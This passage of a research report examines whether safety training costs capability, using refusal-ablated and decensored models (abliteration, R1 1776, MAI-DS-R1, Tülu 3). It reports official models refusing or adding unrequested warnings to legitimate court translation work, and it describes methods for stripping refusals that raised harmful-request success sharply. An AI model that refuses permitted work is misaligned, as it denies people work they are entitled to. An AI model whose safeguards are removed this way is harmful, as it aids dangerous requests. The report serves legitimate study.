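The ordinary score is the answered-only score multiplied by the share of problems answered. For the version with a divergence of 0.843, that is 0.880 × 0.760, or 66.9%. This version scores 15 points below the official model overall, but less than one point below it when only answered problems are counted. Abliterlitics concludes that the edit left the model's mathematical ability intact but made its reasoning less stable.

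This is probably right in part, but the answered-only score is too generous if the unfinished problems were harder than average. Suppose the official model solves 98% of an easier half of the test and 80% of a harder half. If an edited version with the same ability left 24% of the problems unfinished, all from the harder half, it should score about 92% on the rest. A score of 88% would mean a real loss of about 4 points. Comparing the models only on problems that both answered would reduce this bias.

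The MMLU-Pro results also suggest that instability does not explain all of the accuracy some versions lost. Abliterlitics scored this test by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the answer options, without letting it reason first, so the model could not get stuck. The version with the highest divergence still lost 22.4 points, and the one with a divergence of 0.532 lost 10.8. Young's 2026 study also switched reasoning off, so it could not have detected this kind of instability in the models that have a reasoning mode.

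Over this wider range, KL divergence is somewhat useful for predicting GSM8K scores. The three versions above 0.5 have the three lowest scores, and the seven below 0.2 are all within 1.4 points of the official model. Between 0.2 and 0.5, it is less reliable. The version at 0.242 left almost a fifth of the problems unanswered, while the one at 0.282 left fewer unanswered than the official model. The version at 0.282 also has the highest overall GSM8K score in the table, but it lost 16.9 points on a test of recognizing sarcasm, so the edit was not harmless despite the good mathematics score.

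### Whether any model improved

If refusals lowered the official models' scores, at least some refusal-ablated copies should score clearly higher. In Young's 2025 comparison, four of 27 results were gains, the largest being Yi's 1.5 points on GSM8K. That is less than the gain of about 2.5 points needed for statistical significance, even by the more lenient paired standard.

The 2026 study includes 210 comparisons that could show a gain, five for each of the 42 models. The largest gain is 4.9 points on HumanEval, where an edited Olmo 3.1 solved 151 of the 164 problems and the official model solved 143. This is just under the roughly 5.1 points needed to exceed noise. All four edits of Olmo 3.1 raised its HumanEval score, but they are compared with the same official result, so all four would look better if the official model had narrowly failed a few problems. The largest MMLU-Pro gain, 2.5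 points by an edited Gemma 2, is also within noise, and Young had tested the official Gemma 2 with a different version of the evaluation script.

In the hobbyist comparison, the best GSM8K score counting only answered questions is 1.9 points above the official model's, but a gain of about 2.4 points would be needed for statistical significance. The same version lost 6.2 points on MMLU-Pro. One of the two adapters did gain a statistically significant 1.5 points on HellaSwag, assuming that the test used all of its roughly 10,000 questions. But Abliterlitics lists 108 changes, and chance alone would produce two or three significant gains among that many. The adapter also involved additional training, which could have helped for reasons unrelated to refusal. A small rise on HellaSwag is weak evidence of greater ability, since the version that left 24% of its mathematics problems unanswered also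 gained 1.2 points on that test.

Removing refusals could still improve a model's scores if damage from the edit offsets the gain. For example, a gain of one point and a loss of one and a half would match the average loss of 0.5 points in Young's 2026 study. Results from the gentlest edits make this unlikely. Across the nine comparisons for single-edit tool B in the 2025 study, scores changed by between −0.38 and +0.07 points. Unless that tool left most of the refusals in place, damage would have to offset even a one-point benefit almost exactly in three different models on three different tests.

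## Truthfulness and judgment after refusal ablation

Refusal ablation usually does little harm to a model's scores on tests of mathematics, programming and academic knowledge, but TruthfulQA is an exception. TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models of the 2024 experiment, and *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, describes the drop as "stubbornly replicated". The edit may have destroyed some of the model's knowledge. It may instead have left that knowledge intact and made the model more likely to agree with false claims, which is less clearly a loss of capability.

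### Two edits of Qwen3.5-27B

In 2026 a blogger tested an edited version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with more than 200,000 downloads. It scored 83.78% on MMLU, 0.66 points below the official model, which is about the smallest difference a test of that length can detect. It did much worse on TruthfulQA.

TruthfulQA has two multiple-choice scores, which the testing software calculates from the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers. The single-answer score is the share of questions on which the model finds the one correct answer more probable than any false one. The multi-answer score is the average over all questions of

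P(true) / [ P(true) + P(false) ]

where P(true) is the total probability of the true answers and P(false) that of the false ones. One question is whether juice fasts can detoxify the body. A true answer is that no scientific evidence shows this, and a false one is that they remove toxins. If a model gives the true answers a total probability of 0.06 and the false ones 0.04, it scores 60% on the question. An edit that shifts 0.01 from the true answers to the false ones lowers the score to 50%, even if the model has forgotten nothing.

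The publisher of the popular edit had called it crude. It used a direction chosen by a rule of thumb, with no check for side effects. The blogger bet that about 75% of the TruthfulQA loss came from this carelessness, partly because the 2024 experiment had lowered a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by only 1.4 points. To test this, the blogger edited the same official model with the 2024 method, which compares many candidate directions and rejects those that disturb the model's answers to harmless prompts.

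| Qwen3.5-27B | Official | Popular edit | Careful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, single-answer | 40.27% | 34.52% (−5.75) | 35.25% (−5.02) |
| TruthfulQA, multi-answer | 58.36% | 51.34% (−7.02) | 52.20% (−6.16) |
| Refusals of 39 harmful requests | 35 | 7 | 0 |

The careful edit recovered only about an eighth of the loss on either score. The blogger concluded that the other 88% or so was intrinsic to abliteration. The refusal counts support this, since the careful edit removed more refusals, so its smaller loss was not simply the result of removing fewer. The blogger explains that checking for side effects on harmless prompts protects only the behavior those prompts bring out. TruthfulQA's questions are closer to the subjects models refuse to discuss, so a model may answer them with the same caution that the edit removes. The careful edit had a KL divergence of only 0.034 on harmless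 prompts, so that check did not reveal the loss.

Of the 817 questions, the official model got 329 right, the popular edit 282 and the careful edit 288. Both drops are larger than sampling error would explain, so the loss is well established for this model. The 88% is much less certain because it depends on the six-question gap between the two edits. By the rule of thumb for paired scores, carelessness could account for none of the 5.75-point loss or as much as four points of it. The blogger also made only one careful edit of one model.

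Both edits also used a refusal direction calculated as a difference of average activations. The experiment therefore shows that choosing more carefully among such directions helped little. A direction calculated another way might have done less harm.

### How much of the loss is avoidable

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* used optimization to find a direction to erase, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts. In seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, erasing the usual difference-of-averages direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 5.6 points on average, while erasing the optimized direction lowered them by 3.1. The optimized direction reduced the loss from 7.5 points to 2.9 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but only from 3.0 to 2.7 in the 3-billion-parameter one. Scores fell in every model, by at least 1.8 points.

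The figures for Qwen3.5-27B also conflict. A model card hosted by FriendliAI lists a multi-answer loss of 7.0 points for the popular edit, which matches the blogger's result, but only 3.2 points for a version made with a search-based tool. If that version refuses as rarely as the others, more than half of the loss was avoidable.

The search-based version scored 91.5% on GSM8K, compared with 83.8% for the official model. Few ablated models have shown a gain nearly as large. The same card calls this a genuine improvement in mathematical reasoning, but the edited version may have scored higher because its responses ended more cleanly. The official model's score drops to 75.9% under a more flexible rule for finding the answer in the response. Such a rule should normally find more correct answers, so the official model was probably writing something after its answer that interfered with the script.

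Removing refusals by any method may cause some loss of truthfulness. Arditi and colleagues note that an earlier study found lower TruthfulQA scores after fine-tuning had removed a model's safeguards, without any direction being erased. But fine-tuning on harmful answers could also teach a model to be less truthful, so the two methods may lower the score for different reasons.

### Translating and summarizing criminal cases

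Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use open-weight models to draft translations and summaries. Criminal rulings often describe violence and sexual abuse in detail. For *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a test from 100 of the most severe passages in the court's public rulings. They wrote 5,200 requests to translate or summarize these passages in German, French, Italian and English, and gave them to five official models.

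Gemma 4 31B almost never refused to translate, but it added a warning about the content to 26.5% of its translations. Llama 3.3 70B both refused and added warnings, so Wuhrmann and colleagues chose it for refusal ablation. Ablation reduced its refusals from 6.8% to zero and its warnings from 7.9% to 5.1%.

On general benchmarks, the pattern was the same as for Qwen3.5-27B. TruthfulQA fell 7.1 points, from 71.5 to 64.4, while MMLU fell 0.7, HellaSwag fell 0.2 and IFEval rose 0.5. The edit also affected requests unrelated to the court's work. In another test, it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 14.5% to 55.5%.

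Translation quality hardly changed. Three other models graded the translations from 1 to 5, ignoring any warnings, and the average grade fell by 0.01 to 0.09 points, depending on the grader. Wuhrmann and colleagues did not check these grades against human experts, but each grader marked both versions, so a consistently harsh or lenient grader would not have affected the comparison.

The edited model's summaries may even have been better. A grader judged that the official model had left out or softened explicit details in 12.3% of its summaries, and the edited model in 3.7%. Wuhrmann and colleagues treat these figures cautiously because they come from a single grader, graders often disagreed on this point, and the length of a summary affects how much it must leave out. But when they read some of the summaries, they found that the official model sometimes omitted crucial details of an offense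 that the edited model kept. Such omissions make a summary worse for a court, and a count of refusals would miss them.

### Stock predictions

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for changes in a task that gives a model no reason to refuse. The model plays the research director of an investment fund, reads analysts' briefs and a debate about a company, and predicts whether its stock will rise or fall. It also states its confidence and writes one sentence admitting a weakness in its decision. Short-term stock movements are nearly unpredictable, so a consistent difference between two models reflects their inclinations more than their knowledge.

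Fafuła tested four models on 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, asking for each prediction five times. The models were the official versions of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, and an edited version of each. Each model made 5,400 predictions, for a total of 21,600. The official models never refused.

| Change after the edit | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
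| Predictions that the stock will rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the admission | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of the admission | −0.95 | −2.17 |

The increase in optimism is the strongest result. Fafuła had predicted it in writing before collecting the data, and it appeared in 16 of the 18 weeks for each model. The market's rise of about 15% over the period can't explain the difference between the official and edited models, because both read the same briefs. The edited models were also more optimistic than the official ones in the weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

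Fafuła gives most weight to the fact that the two models' confidence changed in opposite directions, arguing that both should have become more confident if abliteration simply made models less inhibited. But Gemma's average confidence fell by less than 0.01, a statistically significant but very small change. The share of Gemma's predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%, but Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data, because the one specified in advance, 0.45, left almost no predictions to count. The result for words of uncertainty is also exploratory, because Fafuła settled the word list only after the run.

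No version could predict the market. The edited Gemma earned more than the official one in rising weeks and less in falling weeks, as a model would if it had only become more optimistic. If a model predicts a rise with probability u, regardless of the company, and stocks rise with probability m, the share of its predictions that come true is

u · m + (1 − u)(1 − m)

With m at 0.55, increasing u from 0.50 to 0.62 raises this share from 50.0% to 51.2%. With m at 0.45, the same change lowers it to 48.8%. A test run only in a rising market would make the more optimistic model appear to have skill it doesn't have.

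Fafuła didn't test copies with a random direction erased, so the study can't show whether the optimism comes from losing refusals or from any edit to the weights. Both edited models come from the publisher of the Qwen3.5-27B version that the blogger tested, and a more careful edit might have changed the predictions less. The experiment used one role, in Polish, over one four-month period.

### Two faults in the software

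Fafuła twice nearly attributed to abliteration an effect that the software around the model could have caused. An earlier pilot compared an official model with an edited one, but different programs had compressed them in different ways. The edited model gave fewer low-confidence predictions, which seemed to show that abliteration removes doubt. With uncompressed models, however, low confidence became more common in the edited Gemma. The pilot's predictions were also unstable, with both rises and falls in 45% of the sets of five, compared with 5 to 9% in the main experiment.

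The other fault was an outdated chat template that the publisher had included with the edited Gemma. A chat template is the file that arranges instructions and messages into the format a model expects. This one wrapped the instructions in stray brackets and turned their line breaks into literal characters, so the edited model received a garbled version of the official model's input. Fafuła found this by comparing the exact text and token counts that reached each model. The garbling may not have changed the results much, but Fafuła discarded all of the edited Gemma's predictions and collected them again with the official template.

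Ordinary comparisons of edited models can have both faults. If two downloaded models come with different templates, someone who runs the same benchmark on both is comparing the templates as well as the weights, and can't tell this from the scores.

### Lost knowledge, agreeableness or caution

Erased facts are the simplest explanation for the TruthfulQA losses, but are unlikely to be the main cause. An edit that removed enough knowledge to lower TruthfulQA scores by five to seven points should have lowered MMLU scores by more than the observed 0.7 points, since MMLU covers law, medicine and history.

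Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, provides more direct evidence by studying whether small models admit that they don't know an answer or invent one. In a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, pushing the activations away from the direction for admitting ignorance turned most of these admissions into invented answers. The model still correctly answered the questions it had originally got right, so it had lost its caution about what it didn't know but kept its knowledge. However, this direction concerns ignorance, and Joad and colleagues found that the directions for different kinds of refusal overlap only partly, so the result may not fully apply to removing safety refusals.

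Edited models may also become more agreeable. Arditi and colleagues asked the official and edited versions of Llama 3 8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The official model's answer rejected the premise, while the edited model's answer acknowledged that there was no definitive proof but suggested reasons why governments might hide the truth, such as national security and fear of panic. Edited models don't accept every false premise, however. The edited Llama 3 70B still answered that the Earth is round.

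Training a model to be warmer can make it less truthful. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested warmer versions of several models on TruthfulQA and other benchmarks, and excluded refusals from scoring. The warmer models were less reliable and more likely to flatter the user. The warmer version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama refused 66 of 14,000 TruthfulQA prompts, compared with 184 for the original, but in a Mistral model refusals on the same test rose from 94 to 261. Warmth and willingness to answer can therefore change separately, so removing a model's refusals does not necessarily make it warmer.

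A third possibility, proposed by the blogger, is that refusing a request and doubting a claim depend on the same caution. The true answer on TruthfulQA is often a denial or an admission that evidence is lacking, as with the juice fasts. A model made less likely to object would assign such answers lower probability. The decline in words of uncertainty that Fafuła measured is also consistent with this explanation.

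Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found an overlap of this kind in Llama 3 8B. Some of the same attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, contributed both to refusals and to false answers. But when they steered the model towards truthfulness, it refused less. Their strongest steering raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 14.4% to 26.1% and the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.8% to 74.8%. If the same general caution produced both truthfulness and refusals, making the model more truthful should have made it refuse more.

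That result weakens the shared-caution explanation less than it seems to. With milder steering, accuracy rose only to 15.6% and just 2.2% of harmful requests succeeded. Refusals fell sharply only under strong steering, which may disable a model's safeguards for reasons unrelated to truthfulness. The overlap is good evidence that the two behaviors are connected, but not that strengthening one strengthens the other.

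It is hard to tell from TruthfulQA whether a model has become more agreeable or has lost its caution about popular claims, because the popular falsehood is often also the answer that agrees with the question. Rewording the questions so that the agreeable answer is the true one would help separate the two. An agreeable model would correctly say yes if asked whether it is a myth that juice fasts detoxify the body, so its score should recover. A model that had lost its tendency to doubt popular claims would still tend to get the question wrong.

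### Which of these changes is a loss of capability

Lost knowledge would be a loss of capability on any definition, but if the edit destroyed it, the loss is edit damage and not evidence about the alignment tax. A model that has become more agreeable or less cautious may still have the knowledge but fail to use it. Researchers can test this by asking for the same fact in another way or instructing the model to be skeptical. If the model then answers correctly, the edit changed how it tends to respond and left its knowledge intact.

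The court study shows the same distinction in an official model. Telling Llama 3.3 in one sentence that it was an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court halved its refusals on a sample of 500 requests. The model could already do the work, but safety training had made it less useful to the court, which a developer could reasonably count as a drawback. The edit removed a tendency to refuse without adding any skill.

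The sign of the alignment tax on TruthfulQA can depend on whether truthfulness counts as a capability. Suppose safety training made an official model more careful about popular falsehoods, which raised its score by five points, and refusal ablation then removed that gain. If truthfulness is a capability, safety training would have produced an alignment bonus of five points, which ablation took away. If honesty is instead part of alignment, as Askell and colleagues treat it, capability would not have changed, and ablation would have made the model less aligned in both refusal and honesty.

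The edited models predicted the market no better or worse than the official ones, so their optimism about stocks is not a capability on either view. It still affects anyone who acts on the predictions. In weeks when the Warsaw market fell, following the edited Gemma's predictions for the 20 largest companies lost an average of 0.61%, while following the official model's predictions gained 0.05%.

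## DeepSeek-R1 with political censorship removed

Some official models also refuse for political reasons. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It avoids subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the status of Taiwan. Anyone can download its weights, and within a few months two American companies had trained the censorship out of it. Both reported that their version reasoned as well as the original. An outside test of one version wrongly showed a large loss of reasoning ability because of a faulty server.

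### R1 1776

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776 in February 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the method. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to detect these topics and used it to select 40,000 prompts. Perplexity then produced factual answers to the prompts, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the results. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company did not disclose its sources for these answers.

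On Perplexity's own test of 1,000 prompts, human and AI judges rated about 85% of R1's answers as censored and none of R1 1776's. Such percentages depend heavily on the prompts and on what counts as censorship. DeepSeek's general-purpose model, V3, was rated at about 73% on the same test, but it censored only 13.4% of the 10,030 prompts collected in *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), which R1 censors but other companies' models treat as harmless.

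In its model card, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the company concludes that removing the censorship "had no impact on its core reasoning capabilities". The two models' scores differed by a few tenths of a point on MMLU, on the reading test DROP and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The largest gap was on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition, where *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* gives R1 1776 79.8% and the original 80.96%. (DeepSeek had reported 79.8% for R1 itself, so the article may have swapped the two.)

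This gap means little in either direction because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so 1.16 points is about a third of a problem, a gap that can appear only when a tester averages several attempts. With one attempt per problem, a score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20 / 30), or 7.3 points. By the rule of thumb for paired scores, the models would have to differ by about 14 points for the gap to mean much. Averaging lowers this threshold, but test settings can still matter more than the difference between the models. When Microsoft later gave both models two attempts at each problem, both scored 73.33%, at least six points below either earlier score.

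### The lineage-bench episode

Within days of the release, the user sszymczyk reported that R1 1776 failed at long chains of reasoning, in a post on the model's Hugging Face discussion pages titled *This model performs worse in complex problems compared to the DeepSeek R1*. The post used lineage-bench, a set of family puzzles in which the model is told who is whose ancestor or descendant and has to work out how two of the people are related. Puzzles with more people are longer and require the model to keep track of more steps.

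The documentation by fairydreaming, in *lineage-bench*, describes 200 puzzles at each of four sizes. The table shows the share that each model solved.

| People in the puzzle | R1 | R1 1776, first test | R1 1776, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.965 |
| 16 | 0.980 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| 32 | 0.945 | 0.675 | 0.935 |
| 64 | 0.780 | 0.205 | 0.850 |

In the first test, R1 1776 matched R1 on the small puzzles but scored only 0.205 on the large ones, about what guessing among five answers would give. Perplexity's training seemed to have damaged the model in a way that easier benchmarks could not detect.

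An engineer at Perplexity first suggested that a limit on output length had cut off the model's reasoning. But sszymczyk had set the limit at 16,384 tokens and seen no answer longer than about 10,000. The model began reasoning normally, then drifted into capital letters, dropped or added spaces, put accents on English names and misspelled words such as "ancestor". These errors grew worse as the text went on. That would explain why the model did well on the short puzzles, which it could finish before the errors became serious.

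Perplexity then found a fault in its serving system, the software that runs the model and returns its answers. A copy of R1 1776 that the company had confirmed to be sound scored 0.775 on the 64-person puzzles, nearly the same as R1's 0.780. This check used only 40 puzzles, so the uncertainty was about 13 percentage points either way. Stronger evidence came after the repair, when sszymczyk reran the benchmark and R1 1776 ranked first, scoring 0.850 on the largest puzzles.

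That seven-point lead isn't good evidence that removing censorship improved the model. It is just short of statistically significant if the scores are independent, though a paired comparison might find it significant. When sszymczyk tried even larger puzzles with 128 people, the models scored almost the same. The Perplexity engineer also attributed the remaining differences to noise, since the company had not tried to improve R1's reasoning.

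Statistical tests could not have caught the original mistake, because error bars account for random variation in the questions and answers but not for a broken server. The gap of 57.5 points was about 14 times its standard error, so it looked significant. Reading the reasoning revealed the problem, much as comparing the exact inputs revealed the faulty template in Fafuła's stock-prediction study. Running both models through OpenRouter had not made the conditions equal, because OpenRouter forwards requests to many providers and different companies' systems produced the answers.

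Compressing a model for serving can also undo the removal of censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a compressed copy of a smaller, 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 again refused political topics that the uncompressed version discussed. It also reports that Perplexity's own service used a compressed version until a fix in April 2025.

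### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft also removed the censorship from R1, but tried to make the model safer at the same time. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the training data included about 350,000 examples in many languages on topics where people had reported bias, and 110,000 safety and non-compliance examples from the open Tülu 3 dataset. R1 generated the reasoning and answers for both sets.

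Microsoft tested the original R1, R1 1776 and its own model. MGSM is a set of grade-school mathematics problems translated into several languages.

| Test | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| GSM8K | 95.3% | 95.4% | 94.9% |
| MGSM, English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| MGSM, Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| HumanEval | 86.6% | 84.1% | 86.0% |
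| LiveCodeBench | 53.1% | 48.4% | 63.2% |
| Censored topics: share answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Censored topics: satisfaction with the answer (0–4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |

Both retrained models answered nearly all the prompts on censored topics. Microsoft's model also gave harmful help less than half as often as R1, while its scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed level. If safety training always reduced capability substantially, adding 110,000 safety examples should have lowered those scores. But the other 350,000 examples could have hidden a small loss, and Microsoft did not report results for a version trained without the safety examples.

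R1 1776 scored 8.4 points lower than R1 on Chinese-language mathematics, which Microsoft calls a "significant regression". MGSM has 250 problems in each language, so the drop amounts to 21 problems, more than sampling error would explain even if the two scores were independent. None of the four public benchmarks in Perplexity's comparison tests mathematics in Chinese, so the company could have missed a real loss. R1 1776 matched R1 on the English problems, so it could probably still do the arithmetic. It may have become worse at reasoning in Chinese, or at formatting its answers as the scoring script expected. Given the lineage-bench episode, it is also possible that someone ran the model incorrectly.

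The rest of Microsoft's results suggest that R1 1776 also had a slight general loss. Counting MMLU once, it scored below R1 on 12 of the 17 benchmarks, above it on three and level on two. It scored lower on all five programming tests. Most of these gaps are individually small enough to be noise, and the tests are not fully independent, but "no impact" is a stronger conclusion than the scores support. Microsoft may also have been biased, because it was comparing its own model with a competitor's.

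MAI-DS-R1's ten-point gain on LiveCodeBench is no better evidence that removing censorship helps. Microsoft limited answers on this test to about 8,000 tokens, which penalizes a model that reasons at length. On two related tests, MAI-DS-R1 scored 69.2% to R1's 70.0% at writing whole programs, but 54.0% to R1's 26.0% at completing unfinished ones. A general improvement in programming should have raised both scores. Outsiders would now find these results harder to investigate because they would have to run the enormous model themselves. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* has listed no provider for it since December 12, 2025.

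### Adding censorship on purpose

Naseh and colleagues added censorship to a model's training instead of removing it. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on 1,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training with up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan mixed in. This is a small leave-out experiment that uses censorship data in place of safety data.

| Censored examples added | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
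|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 41.9% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 23.0% | 46.0% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 43.0% | 82.8% |
| 30 | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

Thirty censored examples were enough to make the model censor 95.5% of 200 other prompts about Taiwan. Yet the benchmark scores show no clear loss of capability. All six censored versions did worse than the uncensored one on MATH-500, but none did worse on GPQA Diamond. The MATH-500 score was 3.6 points lower with one censored example and 3.4 points lower with thirty. A real loss ought to grow with the number of examples, so the uncensored version may have had a lucky training run.

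R1's censored replies skip the reasoning stage and give a refusal or, far more often, a stock statement praising China's position. As Naseh and colleagues added more of these replies, their model had a side effect of answering ordinary biology, chemistry and physics questions without reasoning first. Those answers weren't necessarily wrong, but a reasoning model depends on its reasoning for hard problems, so heavier censorship training could plausibly make it less capable.

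### Studies of Qwen

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) of Multiverse Computing removed political refusals from an 80-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 without retraining it, by adjusting its activations as it ran. Their best version reduced refusals on 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics from 92% to 24%. They considered this complete removal because some of the prompts asked for help with things like inciting insurrection. The model still refused 99 of 100 harmful requests.

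The edited model's scores on GSM8K and IFEval hardly changed, but its score on the engineering questions of MMLU-Pro fell from 76.9% to 67.7%. That drop is much too large to be sampling error on nearly a thousand questions, and engineering has nothing to do with Chinese politics. All eight versions of the adjustment García-Ferrero and colleagues tried on this model lowered the engineering score, by between 2.0 and 9.2 points. One version left 27% of the political refusals in place, almost as few as the best version, but lost only 5.4 points. The size of the loss therefore depended on how they adjusted the activations, which suggests it was damage caused by the edit.

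Counting refusals can miss censorship, because a model can answer a question and still follow the government's line. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen models 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen3 8B refused a quarter of them, and two Qwen3.5 models refused none. But an AI judge gave the Qwen3.5 models' answers the maximum score of 5 for following the Chinese government's line, compared with about 1 for their answers to similar questions about Western events.

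Frank also erased a direction for political sensitivity from four models. In three of them, no answers after the edit described the wrong historical event, and human reviewers rated 17 of 32 answers fully accurate, up from 15. The change was small partly because these models had rarely refused the questions before the edit. The fourth model, Qwen3 8B, stopped refusing but invented its answers, replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor in some of them, and only 1% of its answers were accurate. Frank concludes that in this model the direction encoded knowledge of the events as well as the instruction to censor them, a severe case of the contamination that Cristofano found in refusal directions.

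### A narrow stand-in for safety training

Political censorship is useful for studying how training suppresses what a model knows, because researchers can check the facts without asking for anything dangerous. But it is a poor substitute for safety training in estimating the alignment tax, partly because R1 1776 still has whatever safety training R1 had. Comparing the two models therefore shows the effect of removing censorship, not safety training. On Microsoft's 320 harmful requests, R1 1776 complied 48.1% of the time and R1 44.1%, a difference within sampling error.

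Political censorship also affects a much narrower range of topics than safety training does. Naseh and colleagues distinguish "local" censorship, which is specific to one developer, from "global" censorship, which nearly all developers practice, such as refusing to help with weapons or hacking. The two are easy to confuse. OpenAI's o3-mini also declined about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, because many asked for something harmful. With such prompts excluded, the rest are mostly about Chinese politics and history, which mathematics and programming benchmarks don't test. Safety training covers chemistry, medicine and computer security, where a model must distinguish dangerous requests from legitimate ones that use the same knowledge, so it has more opportunity to interfere with abilities that benchmarks measure.

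Political refusals and refusals of harmful requests also seem to be largely separate inside many models. Frank found that the directions for political sensitivity and harmfulness were nearly at right angles in four of five models. In the fifth, Zhipu's GLM-4, the overlap depended on which political prompts Frank used. The separation is less reliable in small models. When García-Ferrero and colleagues removed political refusals from two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 78% in one and from 99% to 55% in the other. But where the two are separate, a model could lose its censorship without losing any capability, even if safety training had made it substantially less capable.

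### Whether regained answers are regained capability

R1 1776 can tell a user what happened in Tiananmen Square, and R1 usually won't. For that user it is a better model. Benchmarks would barely register the difference, though. Suppose that one question in every hundred on a history test concerns a censored topic, and that a model knows the answers to 80% of these but censors 85% of its replies. The censorship costs it

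0.01 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.0068

or about 0.7 points. Equal scores on MMLU are therefore compatible with a large change in what a model will say about China.

The change is a gain in capability only if the original model lacked the knowledge. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested this with 90 questions on censored topics and more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include. Over ten attempts at each question, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stated 26% of the facts. After training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, it stated 73%. The training could not have taught it the facts, so it must have known them already. Frank found a similar gap between languages when Zhipu's GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused some of the same subjects in Chinese.

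Like the refusals in the Swiss court study, this censorship had made the models less useful without reducing their capabilities. However, if a model can state a fact only after being taught that fact, its ability to do so may come from the new training.

R1 1776 is harder to classify because Perplexity trained it on 40,000 factual answers, so some of its correct statements may come from those answers and not from R1. But Naseh and colleagues found little sign that the retraining had made the model better informed. They got the original R1 to answer most of their 10,030 prompts without retraining it, then had two OpenAI models judge which version's answers were more factual. GPT-4.1 chose the original's answers 58% of the time, and o3 chose them 62.5% of the time. In one comparison, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests and a co-author of the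 manifesto Charter 08. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false, and the original R1 had made neither.

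## Tülu 3 and Llama 2: the same recipe with and without safety data

Training the same model with and without safety data measures the alignment tax more directly than comparing downloaded models. Ai2 did this for Tülu 3 in 2024. In 2023, Meta varied the amount of safety data in Llama 2, and researchers at Stanford and Bocconi University ran a similar but smaller experiment. None of the three groups found a clear loss of capability. The models are now several generations old, but few later experiments isolate the effect of safety data this well.

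### The instruction data in Tülu 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models on 939,344 prompts with answers.

| Type of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 36% |
| Programming | 142,275 | 15% |
| General conversation | 116,872 | 12% |
| Safety and non-compliance | 110,983 | 12% |
| Knowledge | 104,982 | 11% |
| Many languages | 100,000 | 11% |
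| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 3% |

The safety prompts come from three datasets. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix each supply 50,000, a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, some worded to get around a model's refusals. The other 10,983 come from CoCoNot, which covers requests a model should not simply carry out, including incomplete and unanswerable ones. CoCoNot also has contrastive prompts, which are acceptable requests that resemble unacceptable ones. Lambert and colleagues found that these helped stop the model from refusing safe requests. A model trained without the safety data therefore misses training on when to answer as well as when to refuse.

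### Leaving the safety data out

Lambert and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model again without the three safety datasets. For comparison, they also trained a version without the mathematics data. All the models in the table below had instruction tuning only. The capability average leaves out the safety score, which Lambert and colleagues include in theirs.

| Test | All data | Without safety data | Change | Change without mathematics data |
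|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 45.5 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
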